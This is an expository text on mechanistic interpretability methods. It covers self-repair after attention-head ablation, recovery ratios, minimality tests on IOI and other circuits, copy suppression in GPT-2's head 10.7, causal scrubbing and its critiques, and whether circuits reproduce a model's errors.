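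McGrath and colleagues measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then compared the direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top token. The direct effect includes only the layer's own contribution to that logit, while the total effect also includes the resulting changes in later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since later layers might depend on the removed layer.

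One reason was that a later attention layer often increased its own contribution. Late MLPs also normally lower the top token's logit, and they lowered it less when the ablated attention layer no longer raised it. In the middle of the model, these two responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. If the same share applied to a head that directly contributes 1 logit to a difference of 3.5, replacing the head would lower the difference by only 0.3. The raw ratio would be 91 per cent, compared with 71 per cent without compensation.

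Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small learned its backup heads because of dropout. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair, so dropout cannot be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues caution against treating a small ablation effect as proof that a component is unimportant.

Their experiment removed whole layers, but self-repair also follows the loss of a single head. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced each head of Pythia-1B with its output on unrelated text and measured the results over a million tokens of ordinary text. They define self-repair as

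self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers were partly repaired, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the compensation was larger than the loss, and the model did better without the head. In IOI, heads that suppress copied names account for part of the repair.

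Some of the compensation does not come from another head or MLP at all. The final layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new factor S′ is lower and the remaining logits increase. For a head with nothing after it except this step, Rushing and Nanda derive

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

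If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. The logit difference is affected much less because it is smaller. If the head contributes 0.5 to a difference of 3.5, the change is 0.07 − 0.51 = −0.44. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30 per cent of the self-repair of direct effects. Replacing a head with its mean does not prevent rescaling. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was strongest, S/S′ was above 1 in 98.75 per cent of cases after mean replacement and in 90.66 per cent after replacement with random draws.

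Later layers can also respond to a replacement without any backup switching on. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous one wrote, even without intervention. The reversal grows or shrinks with the earlier layer's contribution. If replacing a head weakens that contribution, the next layer may have less to reverse, so the net loss would be smaller than the head's direct effect. This pattern is unlikely to explain the IOI backups, because GPT-2 does not show it.

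High recovery supports the claim that the model can produce the behaviour without the head, even if later heads compensate for the replacement. But with such self-repair, the head's computation may still contribute when the model runs normally. Researchers can check for this by comparing what later heads contribute before and after the replacement, or by fixing those heads at their original outputs. Fixing them also removes any effect that the replaced head normally has through them, so it suits name movers better than S-inhibition heads.

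In 2026 an independent researcher found an attention layer that seemed expendable on one prompt and essential on a nearly identical one. The model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, saw a list of four fruits, then three of them again, and had to supply the missing one. In the version that the researcher called clean the answer was "Mango", and in the corrupted version it was "Orange". The researcher zeroed all 16 heads in layer 12:

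| Prompt | Logit of "Mango" minus logit of "Orange" | After zeroing layer 12's attention |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (mango missing) | 9.35 | about 8.7 |
| Corrupted (orange missing) | −10.72 | about 0.1 |

The clean prompt alone gives a recovery of 92.6 per cent, which makes the layer look almost unnecessary. The researcher concluded that other paths duplicate the layer's work on clean prompts but fail on corrupted ones. However, the corrupted prompt is an equally valid puzzle with its own right answer, and there is another possible explanation for the results. Changing which fruit is missing moves the logit difference by 20.1 in the intact model but by only about 8.6 after zeroing, so the layer was responsible for more than half of the effect. Zeroing also shifted the average of the two prompts by about 5 logits towards "Mango", which masked the loss on the prompt where "Mango" was correct.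 This is a single pair of prompts, but it shows why researchers should test both answers before calling a component redundant.

### Replacing heads together

If two heads can substitute for each other, replacing them one at a time gives the wrong picture. Suppose that heads A and B belong to a circuit, and that the logit difference is 3.5 with both intact and 0.5 with both replaced. Single replacements can then give very different results:

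| How A and B combine | Only A replaced | Only B replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (A or B) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Both are needed (A and B) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Their effects add | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

When either head A or head B is enough for the behaviour, recovery is 100 per cent if one of them is replaced but 14 per cent if both are. A circuit that includes both is therefore larger than necessary. But a researcher who removed every head with high recovery would remove both and lose most of the behaviour. There are two smallest circuits, one with A and one with B, and a researcher cannot choose between them from the recovery scores.

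Wang and colleagues allow for this in their definition of minimality, which includes a head in the circuit if removing some set K of other heads makes it matter. Head B would fail the leave-one-out test in *Construct Validity* but pass this one, with K consisting of A. The IOI backups also pass, because they matter once the name movers are removed. This weaker standard is suited to describing everything the model can use, and the leave-one-out test to finding the smallest set that works.

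Testing every combination of heads soon becomes impractical, since the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets. Five heads have only 31 non-empty subsets, so Quirke could measure all of them for each group of five. For larger circuits, researchers can replace all the heads that share a claimed role at once, along with any known backups.

The same applies to attention-free replacements. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes a test of how a model recovers from damaged text, which gives 4, 6 or all 8 heads in a layer uniform attention patterns at once. This prevents heads in the same layer from compensating for one another's loss of selective attention. Later layers can still compensate, and most of the IOI backup heads are in later layers than the earliest name movers.

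### From a constant to the full head

Instead of a single replacement, researchers can run a series that gives the head progressively more to work with:

| Replacement | What the head can still do | What follows if the logit difference survives |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | Write a constant | The head's output need not vary with the prompt |
| Own-position value | Transform information already at the current position | The head need not move information between positions |
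| Fixed average pattern | Collect information from the same places every time | The head need not choose where to read |
| Full head | Everything | Nothing about the head, since this is a check on the code |

Each conclusion in the table also depends on the other premises, including the absence of compensation. The simplest replacement that works limits what we should claim about the circuit. If a head described as searching for a name does equally well with a fixed average pattern, we should describe it only as carrying information from certain positions. If its mean activation is enough, we should not claim even that it carries this information.

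The full head belongs in the series as a check for bugs in the replacement code. Putting a head's own attention pattern and values back through that code should leave the logit difference unchanged. Quirke includes a control of this kind, in which a prompt receives its own activations.

Recovery may not rise at every step. The head described earlier, which mostly attends to the first token, passes with its mean and its average pattern but fails with its own-position value, so the whole series is worth running.

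### Why low recovery does not prove need

Low recovery may come from spoofing, a disruption that Li and Janson distinguish from a real loss of information. Rushing and Nanda's self-repair measure can flag possible cases. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.8, self-repair is −0.3, which they call downstream breakage. The extra 0.3 could come from later components losing information they used or being disrupted by an unfamiliar value, and the measure does not distinguish the two.

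Shi and colleagues found that, for the IOI and year-comparison circuits, replacing only the circuit's activations with those from altered prompts did more harm than replacing the entire model's. Damage therefore doesn't simply measure how much useful computation is missing, since replacing everything should then have been at least as bad. Partial replacement probably did more harm because it mixes activations from two conflicting prompts, while a complete replacement gives the model a consistent set from another prompt. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used zeros instead, so the damage depends on the choice of replacement.

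Low recovery is therefore good evidence of need only once researchers have ruled out better replacements, such as Li and Janson's optimal constant.

### Minimality tests on six circuits

Any fixed threshold for an unnecessary component is partly arbitrary. Shi and colleagues avoid one by comparing each connection in a circuit with connections that are probably irrelevant. For a connection e, they measure

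δ(e) = the average of |score of the circuit − score of the circuit without e|.

The absolute value prevents gains on some prompts from cancelling losses on others. For comparison, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the added connections, and measure the change in the same way, repeating this 10,000 times for the larger circuits and 1,000 times for the others. A connection counts as unnecessary if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that removing it has a larger effect than at least 90 per cent of these random removals. The test becomes stricter as the number of connections grows, to limit false alarms.

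They applied this and two other tests to six circuits. For the equivalence test, they checked whether the circuit and the full model were about equally likely to outscore each other on a given prompt. For the independence test, they removed the circuit and checked whether the score of the rest of the model was still statistically related to the full model's. Two of the circuits come from programs that Tracr compiled into transformers, so their true structure is known.

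| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, computing a proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Comparing years | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Disputed |

The Docstring result is disputed because the paper's main text and an appendix conflict. The circuit passes according to the main text, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of its connections differ significantly from random ones, and only the induction and Tracr circuits are minimal.

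Shi and colleagues then removed connections cumulatively, starting with those that mattered least. They could remove about 20 per cent of the connections in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the year-comparison circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. This is better evidence of overspecification than high scores from single removals, because the connections were removed together and heads outside the circuit could not compensate. The IOI circuit's faithfulness did not fall steadily as more connections were removed, which they attribute to mechanisms such as the negative name movers.

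The IOI circuit also failed the independence test, so the rest of the model still held task-relevant information after the circuit was removed. The circuit is therefore both overspecified, because it includes connections it doesn't need, and incomplete, because it omits others that help the model with the task. On the equivalence test, it outscored the full model on 24 per cent of prompts, when a perfect match would give about half. The figure for the year-comparison circuit was 7 per cent.

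The comparison with random paths assumes that those paths are irrelevant, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. More importantly, even with a minimal set of connections, the description of what each head does can be more complex than necessary. Deleting connections cannot show that a fixed attention pattern would have been enough for a head.

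### A circuit with about ninety readers

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a circuit in which almost any single head looks dispensable. Gao and Gao studied how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn to classify sentences from examples in the prompt. Each prompt contains up to twelve sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label such as "foo" or "bar", and ends with a new sentence for the model to label. The score is the log probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, which equals the logit difference when each label is a single token.

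In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers record the class of each sentence at the position of its label. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads attend to the labels of sentences in the same class as the new one and copy those labels. About two dozen "brake" heads suppress the most recent label. With twelve examples, the model's average score was 0.68.

Replacing any single reader with its mean lowered the score by at most 0.09, a recovery of about 87 per cent or more. Replacing twenty readers together, on a fresh set of prompts, lowered it by 0.74, removing roughly the whole preference. Replacing twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by only 0.02. In Llama-3.2-3B, none of the 288 heads tested changed the score by more than 0.12, and 271 changed it by no more than 0.03. But when Gao and Gao replaced the 24 strongest brakes in that model together, the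 score rose by 1.90.

Each reader has a small effect, and these effects add up. High recovery here does not mean that the readers are backups for one another. If the direct contributions of heads produce a score of M, and no head contributes more than β, at least M/β heads must contribute. No head in Qwen3-4B contributed more than 0.2, so a score of 1.3 would require at least seven heads.

Gao and Gao also tested whether a few readers could compensate for the rest if their outputs were larger. On prompts with rare words as labels, replacing seventeen of the twenty readers lowered the score by 0.89. Multiplying the outputs of the other three by four reduced the drop only to 0.46, and multiplying them by eight gave a worse result. The seventeen readers must therefore supply something that these three lack. A researcher who tested each reader alone could easily conclude that none of them is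 needed, although the behaviour depends on most of their combined contribution. Gao and Gao did not run the conditional test that Wang and colleagues use, so their results don't show which readers become necessary once others are removed.

An average score can hide what a head does. For example, replacing the brake heads nearly triples the score but also leaves the model biased towards whichever label came last. Reordering the examples hardly changes the intact model's average score, so a test that reports only averages could miss this bias.

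Gao and Gao also tested the circuit as a whole. They kept the named heads and late MLPs at the last position, replaced all the other heads there, and let the model run normally at earlier positions. The result depended on the replacement values. With means from ordinary text, the score on prompts with symbol labels such as "foo" fell from 0.55 to −0.88. Keeping a random set of heads gave −0.79, and keeping none gave −0.81. The low score is little evidence about the circuit, because these means were so far from the heads' usual outputs that the test could not distinguish a good set of heads from a bad one.

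Replacements from similar prompts separated the named heads from random ones, but the first version of that test contained a mistake. Each replacement came from the next prompt in the dataset, which often had the same sentences with different labels. When the labels were symbols, that prompt followed the same rule for assigning them, so the replacement could help the model. A circuit of 79 heads appeared to score 0.49 above the intact model. When Gao and Gao instead drew replacements from other prompts with the same pair of labels, the same circuit scored 0.28 below the intact model. Recovery, as a share of the intact score, fell from 189 to 49 per cent.

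Gao and Gao later added 110 heads that matter when the labels are meaningful words. The enlarged circuit of 189 heads scored 0.89 above the intact model on symbol labels, a recovery of about 260 per cent. They consider the circuit complete within the layers that carry out the lookup, since removing the other heads in those layers no longer does any harm. But removing those heads raises the score well above the intact model's, so the circuit still leaves out heads that normally reduce the preference.

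## Replacing a head with only its claimed mechanism

Replacing a head with its mean activation or fixing its attention pattern removes information that its claimed mechanism depends on. Researchers can also build a replacement that keeps only the claimed mechanism. High recovery then supports the description of the head, while low recovery suggests that the head does something the description leaves out.

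In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues replaced head 10.7 of GPT-2 small with only its claimed mechanism. This head is one of the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, but they wanted to explain what it does on ordinary text.

### Copy suppression in head 10.7

Their explanation has three steps, shown here with the text "All's fair in love and". First, earlier layers predict "love", a word already in the text, as the next word. Head 10.7 then attends from "and" back to "love". Finally, the head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for the correct word, "war". On IOI prompts, the name movers predict the correct name and the head partly suppresses it, but not by enough to change the model's top prediction.

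This head suppressed copying more than any other head in GPT-2 small, both on IOI prompts and on repeated sequences of random tokens, so "negative name mover" is a narrow label for it.

The head's weights fit the explanation. McDougall and colleagues used each token's unembedding vector as the query and found that, for 95.72 per cent of tokens, the best-matching key in the vocabulary was the token's own. For 84.70 per cent of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head would suppress most when attending to it. In their sample from the 5 per cent of predictions that the head affected most, 80 per cent followed all three steps.

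### Deleting everything else

This evidence shows that the head suppresses copies, but the head might also do other things. To find out how much else it does, McDougall and colleagues split its output at position t into one contribution from each position s:

r(s) = A(t,s) · x(s) W_V W_O.

They then altered these contributions in two ways. The OV ablation restricts what the head writes. If u(s) is the unembedding vector of the token at s, scaled to length 1, each contribution becomes

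min(0, r(s) · u(s)) u(s).

If the head attends to "love" and writes −3 along the "love" direction and 1 in an unrelated direction, the replacement keeps only the −3. If the head instead writes +2 along the "love" direction, the replacement keeps nothing, because raising the logit of "love" is not copy suppression.

The QK ablation restricts which source tokens the head can use. It keeps the contributions from the 5 per cent of source tokens that the model predicts most strongly at t, and replaces the others with their means. The logit lens estimates these predictions by applying the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model. The ablation does not recompute attention, so the remaining tokens keep their original attention weights.

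The test measures only what head 10.7 adds directly to the final logits, which accounts for most of its effect on the model's loss. This also keeps the result from being affected by head 11.10, which suppresses copies too and often compensates when head 10.7 is ablated.

### The effect-explained score

McDougall and colleagues compare the result with a mean replacement of the same direct contribution:

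effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_mean.

D_kept is the average KL divergence from the unmodified model when the head keeps only the claimed mechanism, and D_mean is the average when the head's output is replaced with its mean. A perfect match scores 100 per cent, and a replacement that does only as well as the mean scores zero. The score has the same form as a normalised recovery ratio with the head's mean as the baseline, but it uses KL divergence instead of the logit difference.

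These are the results on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data:

| Replacement | What the head can still do | Effect explained |
|---|---|---|
| OV ablation | Suppress any token it attends to | 81.1% |
| QK ablation | Write anything, but only from strongly predicted tokens | 95.2% |
| Both | Suppress strongly predicted tokens | 76.9% |

The OV ablation loses 18.9 percentage points of the head's effect, and the QK ablation loses 4.8. Most of the unexplained effect therefore comes from what the head writes rather than which tokens it attends to. The explanation works best on the predictions that the head affects most. When McDougall and colleagues sorted predictions into 100 groups by how much the mean replacement changed them, the combined ablation explained 88.1 per cent of the effect in the top group.

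A score of 76.9 per cent is hard to interpret on its own, because the same test also gives high scores to heads with other roles. McDougall and colleagues ran it on every head in layers 9 to 11, once as above and once also keeping the positive part of each projection. Head 10.7 scored highest, but many others scored above 50 per cent, so a score slightly above 50 per cent would be poor evidence of copy suppression. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) similarly argues that when researchers zero a single head, the effect should exceed that of matched controls on data not used to choose the head.

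### What the other 23 per cent may contain

Some of the unexplained effect is probably a broader form of copy suppression. In 42 per cent of the cases that McDougall and colleagues examined, the token the head attended to was among the ten it suppressed most, but was not the most suppressed. In 90 per cent of those cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to the attended one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The related tokens' vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.520, where 1 means the same direction. The OV ablation keeps only the "prisons" direction, so it probably removes much of the suppression of "prison".

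The score also depends on the measure. With the average change in loss instead of KL divergence, the combined ablation explained 82 per cent of the head's effect, but with the average size of the change, ignoring its sign, it explained only 45 per cent. Head 10.7 makes almost as many predictions worse as it makes better, and these effects cancel when the signed changes are averaged. KL divergence can also miss effects, because when the correct token has a tiny probability, a change in its logit can alter the loss considerably but hardly affect the KL divergence. The QK ablation is likely to delete such effects because it keeps only tokens that the model already predicts strongly.

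A stricter test showed a larger gap in the account of the head's attention. McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention to each token using only the part of the residual stream that lies along that token's unembedding vector, and left the OV circuit intact. This explained 25 per cent of the head's effect. The figure rose to 61 per cent when they included related tokens and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary.

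The 95.2 per cent from the QK ablation therefore shows that most of the head's effect comes from tokens the model is predicting, but not that the strength of the prediction determines how much attention each token gets. Even the improved version differed from the original model by a KL divergence of at least 0.1 in 57 of 6,000 cases. In 39 of these, the head attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues think these are mostly copy suppression that their replacement missed, but they also conclude that the head has other important functions.

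### Negative heads and self-repair

Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair that follows the loss of the IOI name movers. Normally, the name movers predict the correct name, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to it and lower its logit. Without that prediction, the two heads attend to the name less and subtract less from the logit difference, which compensates for the loss.

To measure this, McDougall and colleagues compared each later component's direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, x, with its contribution afterwards, y. A component's share of the repair is

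(y − x) / Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ), summed over all components after the name movers.

If a negative head's contribution goes from −1.0 to −0.4 and the total increase is 2.0, the head accounts for 30 per cent of the increase. The two negative heads together accounted for 39 per cent. Some of the rest came from backup heads, which, unlike the negative heads, attend more to a name when the name movers are gone than when the name movers copy it.

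The negative heads also respond to more than the predicted name's unembedding vector. Head 10.7 normally attends more to the correct name than to the repeated one, and this preference depended slightly more on the part of the name movers' output perpendicular to that vector than on the parallel part. McDougall and colleagues do not know what the perpendicular part represents.

### How causal scrubbing works

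For head 10.7, researchers could write a formula for the claimed mechanism. Causal scrubbing, a method Chan and colleagues developed at Redwood Research, requires only a claim about what information each part of the model carries. It then replaces activations with those from other inputs in every way that should make no difference if the claim is true.

Their example is a model that receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, and D tests whether either number passes. A fourth component, C, is irrelevant, and so is the third number. If the input is (5, 6, 7), A's activation can come from a run on (8, 0, 4), since 8 is also greater than 3. C's activation can come from any input.

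The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset.
2. For each important component that feeds into the output, draw another input on which the claimed feature has the same value.
3. For the irrelevant components that feed into the output, use their activations on one random input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for whatever feeds into each important component, with the newly drawn input as the reference, until the model's own inputs are reached.
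5. Compute the output with all the replacements in place, and compare average performance over many reference inputs with that of the unmodified model.

If the hypothesis is only that one head does not matter, this amounts to resample ablation of that head. If the hypothesis is that a name mover's output depends only on the correct name, the replacement comes from another prompt with the same correct name, even if the rest of the prompt differs.

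Causal scrubbing is stricter than replacing everything outside the circuit with its mean, partly because random draws bring in information from the wrong prompt. It also replaces activations inside the circuit, which tests what they represent as well as whether they matter. Because it follows each path separately, a single output can depend on many inputs. Chan and colleagues combined up to 51 inputs in one test on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance.

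Variengien, who worked on the original IOI study, applied causal scrubbing to the IOI circuit using prompts with the same template but random names. The circuit recovered 50 per cent of the logit difference, compared with 87 per cent in the original test, which used mean activations. A stricter version, which limited the circuit mostly to direct interactions between its heads, recovered 22 per cent.

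Variengien gives two reasons for the drop from 87 to 50 per cent. Random draws do more damage than means here, and in the original test, correct induction-head outputs reached the name movers by routes outside the circuit and helped them. The 50 per cent figure is an average over 100 samples with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points. If the samples were independent, its standard error would be about 6 points, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

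### Four revisions of an induction hypothesis

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a companion to the main post, tests the usual account of induction in an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads. The researchers chose positions in web text where induction was likely to help. The model's loss there rose from 0.160 to 0.213 when they replaced the outputs of two induction heads with their outputs on other text. The scores below give the share of this 0.053 increase avoided under each hypothesis.

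In the usual account, an induction head's queries and values come directly from the token embeddings, and its keys come from a previous-token head in layer 0. The researchers tested each claim separately and then all three together:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Other layer-0 heads also contribute, with attention patterns from other text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
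| Queries and keys can also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The previous-token head and three other layer-0 heads run normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three layer-0 heads read only their own position when forming queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The usual account was badly incomplete, even though two of its three claims scored fairly well alone. Because the last hypothesis in the table makes a more specific claim, the researchers preferred it to the one that scored 91 per cent. They then raised its score from 86 to 89 per cent by allowing for some of the previous-token head's unusual attention patterns.

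One part of a larger test replaces the attention-weighted values of three layer-0 heads with the value at the current position. These heads often attend to earlier copies of the current token, but in layer 0 every copy has the same value, so reading the current position gives the same result. This replacement raised the score for queries from 87 to 97 per cent. Attention patterns from other text had worked less well, presumably because the copies there were in different places. For induction, these heads do not need to search for earlier copies.

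### Can either method detect an overspecified hypothesis?

The researchers found this simplification by proposing and testing it. Neither head replacement nor causal scrubbing searches for simplifications automatically, and neither lowers a hypothesis's score for keeping too much. A replacement that keeps everything a head does scores 100 per cent. So does a causal scrubbing hypothesis in which every detail of every activation matters, because it allows no replacements.

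Suppose researchers claim that the S-inhibition heads transmit the repeated name, the position where it first appears and the sentence template. Causal scrubbing would then draw replacements only from prompts that match on all three, so the hypothesis could pass even if the model never used the template. To check for this, the researchers would have to drop the template from the hypothesis and run the test again. If the score stayed the same, the hypothesis didn't need the template. Dropping the name as well should lower the score, because the model does use the name.

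For head 10.7, adding the QK ablation to the OV ablation removes the specific contributions of 95 per cent of source tokens, but lowers the score only from 81.1 to 76.9 per cent. We can therefore describe the head as suppressing tokens the model is about to repeat, without claiming that it needs to suppress every token it reads. The minimality test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* is similar, but removes connections instead of parts of a description.

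Causal scrubbing is better at exposing incorrect details. A more specific claim about what an activation represents usually allows more replacements, so it has more chances to fail. Chan and colleagues tested a claim about which three heads inform the parentheses model's output, along with two claims about what those heads depend on. The first claim scored 88 or 84 per cent when they added one of the other two, depending on which, and 72 per cent when they added both.

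A claimed mechanism can pass the test with a wrong detail if the dataset never separates that detail from the right one. Chan and colleagues warn that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated in the data. On ABBA prompts alone, for example, it cannot distinguish a name mover that finds the correct name from one that always copies the first name.

They also suggest letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis and checking whether the score changes sharply. This could reveal that the hypothesis omits something important, such as the negative name movers, whose absence can make the rest of a circuit look more effective than it is. But the adversary only adds restrictions on the replacements, so it would not find unnecessary details in the hypothesis.

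### Later critiques and uses

Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small artificial programs whose workings they knew. It generally ranked hypotheses correctly, but it also gave some false ones a perfect score. One program was meant to add up a list of numbers whose last entry was 1 or −1, but its answer was always 2 too high. A false hypothesis said that the program ignored the last number. Replacing that number with 1 or −1 at random made the error 0 in a quarter of cases, 4 in another quarter and 2 in the rest. The average error was still 2, so the false hypothesis scored 100 per cent.

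Comparing the error on each input would have exposed the problem. A defender of the original measure replied that this comparison can also penalise a good explanation for failing to reproduce random noise in the model.

The second problem that Scheurer and colleagues describe is that causal scrubbing does not test how each unit in a hypothesis works internally. If a hypothesis treats a group of components as one unit that sorts a list, causal scrubbing cannot show which sorting method the components use. Similarly, if a hypothesis treats a whole head as one unit, a high score supports the claim about what the head's output represents, but not an explanation of how its queries, keys and values produce that output. Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, found that each method they compared accepts some hypotheses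 that another rejects.

Researchers have adopted resampling more readily than the full causal scrubbing algorithm. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resample ablation a common alternative to mean ablation, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists it as one of two popular ways to validate circuits. However, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits in their weight-sparse models are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing.

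Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later wrote that there had been little follow-up work. He suggested that the method is somewhat annoying to implement and that it makes explanations look bad because, in his view, they are bad. The full procedure can also be slow, since the number of paths through a hypothesis can grow exponentially with its size.

A few months after the original post, one of the researchers admitted they had been wrong to think they knew what the scores meant. An explanation that recovered 50 per cent could be mostly right with minor omissions or basically wrong. The researcher proposed using the scores to search for explanations, then judging those explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

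## High recovery from circuits that misdescribe the model

A circuit can recover almost all of the logit difference and still misdescribe the model. It may leave out the components that cause the model's mistakes, or produce the right answers by a computation that the full model does not use. Averaging recovery over prompts can hide both problems, but other tests can reveal them.

### Circuits that miss the model's errors

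On a small share of IOI prompts, GPT-2 small favours the repeated name. Zhang and colleagues tested whether circuits reproduce these mistakes. For each prompt, they took the model's choice to be the answer with the highest logit from a fixed set of candidates. They then measured how often a circuit made the same choice as the model, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong.

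The tests covered IOI, with two candidates per prompt, Docstring, with 14, and six combinations of model and task from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), using multiple-choice science questions and subtraction. GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 IOI test prompts. The table shows how well four circuits reproduced its choices when the components outside each circuit were set to their mean values over ABC prompts.

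| IOI circuit | Normalised recovery | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 95.6% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 116.7% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 98.7% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 148.6% | 98.3% | 11.4% |

When there are only two candidate answers, a circuit that does not repeat the model's error must give the right answer. The hand-built circuit corrected the errors it did not repeat, about 85 per cent of the model's total, which made it slightly more accurate than the model (about 99.4 per cent against 99.1).

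The recovery ratio can't show whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors. The model gets less than 1 per cent of the prompts wrong, and its logit difference on those prompts is negative. If a circuit changed the logit difference on every one of them from −0.5 to +0.5, the average would rise by less than 0.01, so recovery would go up slightly.

The model makes errors much more often in Docstring, where it gets 35 per cent of the prompts wrong, but recovery is no better a guide there. The last column is the average of the two agreement scores, weighted by the number of prompts in each group.

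| Docstring circuit | Normalised recovery | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 101.7% | 77.1% | 35.8% | 62.5% |
| ACDC, 52 connections | 99.0% | 74.8% | 37.2% | 61.5% |
| ACDC, 129 connections | 72.9% | 67.7% | 53.3% | 62.6% |
| EAP-IG, 500 connections | 65.1% | 65.6% | 69.4% | 66.9% |

The two circuits with nearly perfect recovery reproduced the fewest of the model's errors. The circuit with the lowest recovery matched the model's choices most often overall, so a researcher choosing by recovery would have rejected it.

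The gap between the two agreement scores can also mislead. With random draws instead of means, the gap for the hand-built Docstring circuit shrank from 41.3 to 8.2 percentage points, mainly because the circuit now matched only 47.2 per cent of the model's correct choices. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both scores at several circuit sizes. For tasks with more than two candidates, they also suggest counting how often the circuit gives a different wrong answer.

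### Close calls and rare errors

When a model makes an error, it often prefers the wrong answer by only a small margin, so a slight disturbance could flip its choice. To test whether this explained the low agreement, Zhang and colleagues paired errors with correct answers whose margins were within 0.1 logits of theirs. On the paired IOI prompts, the hand-built circuit with mean replacement matched 94.9 per cent of the model's correct choices and only 14.8 per cent of its errors. The circuit consistently favoured the correct name, whereas noise acting on small margins should have made both scores similarly low.

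Small margins explain more of the gap on MIB. For Llama-3.1-8B on the harder set of science questions, a circuit with 2 per cent of the model's connections reproduced 80.0 per cent of the model's correct choices and 54.9 per cent of its errors. Among correct choices with margins similar to those of the errors, it reproduced only 46.7 per cent. But for Gemma-2-2B on the easier set, gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points remained when comparing choices with similar margins, even in circuits with 5 to 20 per cent of the connections.

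Part of the reason circuits match a model's errors less often than its correct choices may be that errors are too rare to affect the search for a circuit. Rarity cannot be the whole reason for Gemma-2-2B, which got 38 per cent of the harder questions in the search data wrong. A circuit with 1 per cent of its connections matched 80.3 per cent of its correct choices but 54.4 per cent of its errors. On IOI, giving errors half the total weight in an ACDC search raised agreement on errors from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent but lowered agreement on correct choices from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent.

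### Restoring the heads behind the errors

Zhang and colleagues then looked for heads to add to the hand-built IOI circuit. Each addition restored one head's output at one kind of position, such as the correct name or the last token. The search rewarded additions that reproduced the model's errors and penalised enlarging the circuit or losing too many correct choices. It selected 63 of 3,574 possible additions. Zhang and colleagues tested the extended circuit, without further changes, on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong.

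Error agreement rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on correct choices fell from 99.34 to 98.93 per cent. Random additions with the same structure gave error agreement between 17.3 and 41.3 per cent. Shifting the original circuit's logits towards the repeated name, by an amount that lost about as many correct choices, gave only 20.4 per cent. A general bias towards the repeated name is therefore not enough to explain the rise, so the added heads must help to determine which prompts the model gets wrong. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct choices fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the 0.5-point limit that Zhang and colleagues had set.

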